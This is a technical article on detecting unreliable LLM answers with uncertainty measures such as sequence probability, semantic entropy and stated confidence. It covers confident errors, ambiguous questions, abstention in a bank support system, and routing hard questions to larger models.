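Some of these errors occur on questions that the model can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy and five sampled attempts. They then asked the same questions using different prompts. One prompt came from a child working on a school project. The other described two students preparing for a test and contained a few spelling mistakes. The model answered some of the questions incorrectly with these prompts.

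Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated these wrong answers from right ones, but 10% to 40% of the wrong answers were still above it. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy, and found confident errors with all three.

Instruction tuning increased confidence in wrong answers. About 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the smaller 9B version, or slightly more certain. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range in later tests, where models made 9% to 43% of such errors with high certainty.

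The sequence probability can't be higher than the probability of any token in the answer. At the same numerical threshold, it would therefore let through fewer of these errors than the first-token probability does, but also withhold more right answers.

Sampling more answers often doesn't expose a confident error either. In *The Alignment Paradox*, ten new samples reproduced the same false answer for 68.4% of the instruction-tuned models' confident errors. Semantic entropy also misses these errors. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues on these grounds that most uncertainty measures test whether a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are correct.

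This criticism is correct about single answers but overstates the case against the measures. Agreement and correctness coincide often enough for a threshold to raise accuracy, as the Mistral figures of 75% and 31% show. Catching the remaining errors requires evidence from outside the model, such as a source document, a calculator or a person.

### Doubt about the model itself

A score computed from one model's probabilities can't show whether those probabilities are wrong. The derivation of G-NLL leaves out the divergence term, which measures this error. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) proves how serious this omission can be.

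Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the true distribution is the same, the model has no error. If only the third answer is right, the error is −log 0.2 = 1.61 nats. Any score computed from the model's probabilities is the same in both cases. With K possible answers, the least probable one has a probability of at most 1/K, so the error can always be at least log K without changing the score.

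Sequence probability is more useful when each question has exactly one right answer. A low probability for the most likely answer then proves that the model is missing something. If no answer has a probability above 0.2, the right answer doesn't either, so the model's error, measured as the negative log probability of the right answer, is at least 1.61 nats.

A high top probability offers weaker protection against wrong answers, and the amount of protection depends on the model's average loss. Suppose a model's average loss on the right answers is 0.3 nats, and it gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.9 on 60% of questions. When one of these confident answers is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.1, so the loss is at least −log 0.1 = 2.30 nats. At most 0.3 / (2.30 × 0.6), or about 22%, of the confident answers can therefore be wrong. Calculating this limit requires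 labelled questions, because the average loss can't be calculated from the model's probabilities alone.

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of questions with several right answers, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They estimated how probable each answer should be from how often Wikipedia mentions the fact. The table shows how often each measure correctly identifies which of two questions has the larger model error. Guessing would score 0.5. For the first two measures, the ranges cover six models.

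| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sequence probability | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.49 to 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 to 0.87 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.58 to 0.60 |

Comparing different models worked well when there was one right answer, as expected of a measure that uses more than one model. When there were several right answers, it was no better than the other measures. But this test is stricter than deciding whether to accept an answer. A model that always names Elsa as a princess in *Frozen* is right every time, but its probabilities differ from Wikipedia's, which give Anna a third of the total.

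### Several right answers or an unclear question

If a question has N equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly over them, each has an NLL of log N. With eight good answers, the NLL is 2.08 even if the model makes no mistake. A threshold set on questions with one right answer will then reject many right answers to questions with several.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses three versions of each of 539 questions. The first has one right answer. The second accepts any of several answers, such as either of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third leaves out information needed to answer, so a response counts as right only if it asks for clarification. The table shows PRR averaged over five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

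| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Number of distinct meanings, estimated from a similarity graph | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
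| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every measure became worse once the questions were less clear-cut. Sequence probability held up about as well as the measures that need many samples.

When a question has several right answers, the model looks too uncertain. When a question is unclear, the model looks too certain, because models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered it, with lower uncertainty than for ordinary wrong answers. Raising the threshold makes the problem with multiple right answers worse, and lowering it makes the problem with unclear questions worse.

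Separating ambiguous questions from the others first avoids this conflict. A program could ask the user what an ambiguous question means and apply the threshold only to the others. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that a signal for ambiguity helps predict errors from uncertainty, although its method needs training questions labeled for ambiguity.

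### Withholding answers in a deployed system

The bank Capital One uses a confidence threshold in a system that helps its customer-support staff. The system searches about 8,500 internal documents, and a language model writes an answer from the passages it finds. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* reports that when the system displayed 70.1% of its answers, 95% of the displayed answers were right.

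The system would therefore show 701 of 1,000 answers, and about 35 of those would be wrong. How many correct answers it loses by hiding the other 299 depends on its overall accuracy. If 850 of the 1,000 answers were correct, about 184 of the hidden ones would be correct.

This system scores answers with a small trained network instead of sequence probability. The network reads the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each token of the answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. Its developers trained it on answers that subject experts had checked, so the method needs a steady supply of expert labels. The training loss also penalises any gap between average confidence and average accuracy, which encourages calibration. Like sequence probability, the method needs only one answer per question. The developers rejected repeated sampling as too slow for staff who are helping a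 customer.

The bank also encountered unclear questions. For example, a question about the payment deadline for one type of card can bring up several similar documents, each for a different version of the card. The model may then give a confident answer about the wrong version.

### Passing hard questions to a larger model

Withheld questions can go to a larger model instead of a person, as in the systems that *ReDAct* studies. Sequence probability works well here because it is most useful for separating hard questions from easy ones, and the small model has already calculated it.

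In the earlier example, the small model keeps 600 questions and gets 540 right. Suppose a larger model would get 560 of those 600 right, and 320 of the other 400. The table compares four ways of using the two models, assuming the larger one costs ten times as much per answer.

| Method | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 700 | 1,000 |
| Pass on 400 questions at random | 772 | 5,000 |
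| Pass on the 400 with the highest NLL | 860 | 5,000 |
| Large model only | 880 | 10,000 |

Using the score to choose which questions to pass on accounts for 88 of the extra right answers. Passing on the same number of random questions would produce the rest at the same cost. Most of the remaining accuracy gap with the large model comes from questions that the small model answers wrongly but confidently, because these are never passed on. The gain would shrink if the large model failed on the same questions as the small one, so developers should measure the large model's accuracy on the questions passed to it rather than on the whole test.

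Passing on a fixed share of questions needs no calibration. If the questions become harder over time, the cost stays constant but accuracy falls, whereas with a fixed threshold the cost rises.

### Without token probabilities or temperature zero

G-NLL needs a service that allows greedy decoding and returns the log-probability of each chosen token. OpenAI and DeepSeek have offered log-probabilities, while some of Google's newer Gemini models ignore the temperature setting. Access can differ between models from the same provider, so users need to check the documentation for the exact model. They can also send one open-ended prompt several times at temperature zero. If the answers diverge within the first few words every time, the service is probably still sampling.

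If log-probabilities are available but greedy decoding is not, a program can use the NLL of the returned answer or the lowest NLL among several samples.

When log-probabilities are unavailable, a program can sample several answers and compare their meanings. In tests by Goloburda and colleagues on questions with one right answer, the estimated number of distinct meanings and sequence probability both scored 0.580. However, sampling multiplies the computation needed for each question.

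Asking the model how confident it is takes much less compute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, for instruction-tuned models, stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. The usefulness of stated confidence depends heavily on the model. On questions with one right answer, its PRR was 0.855 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B.

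A third option is to use another model's probabilities. According to *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence*, Shrivastava and colleagues showed in 2023 that the probabilities of a smaller open model can help estimate a larger closed model's confidence. This works to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models, which a developer can test on a few hundred labelled answers before relying on the method.
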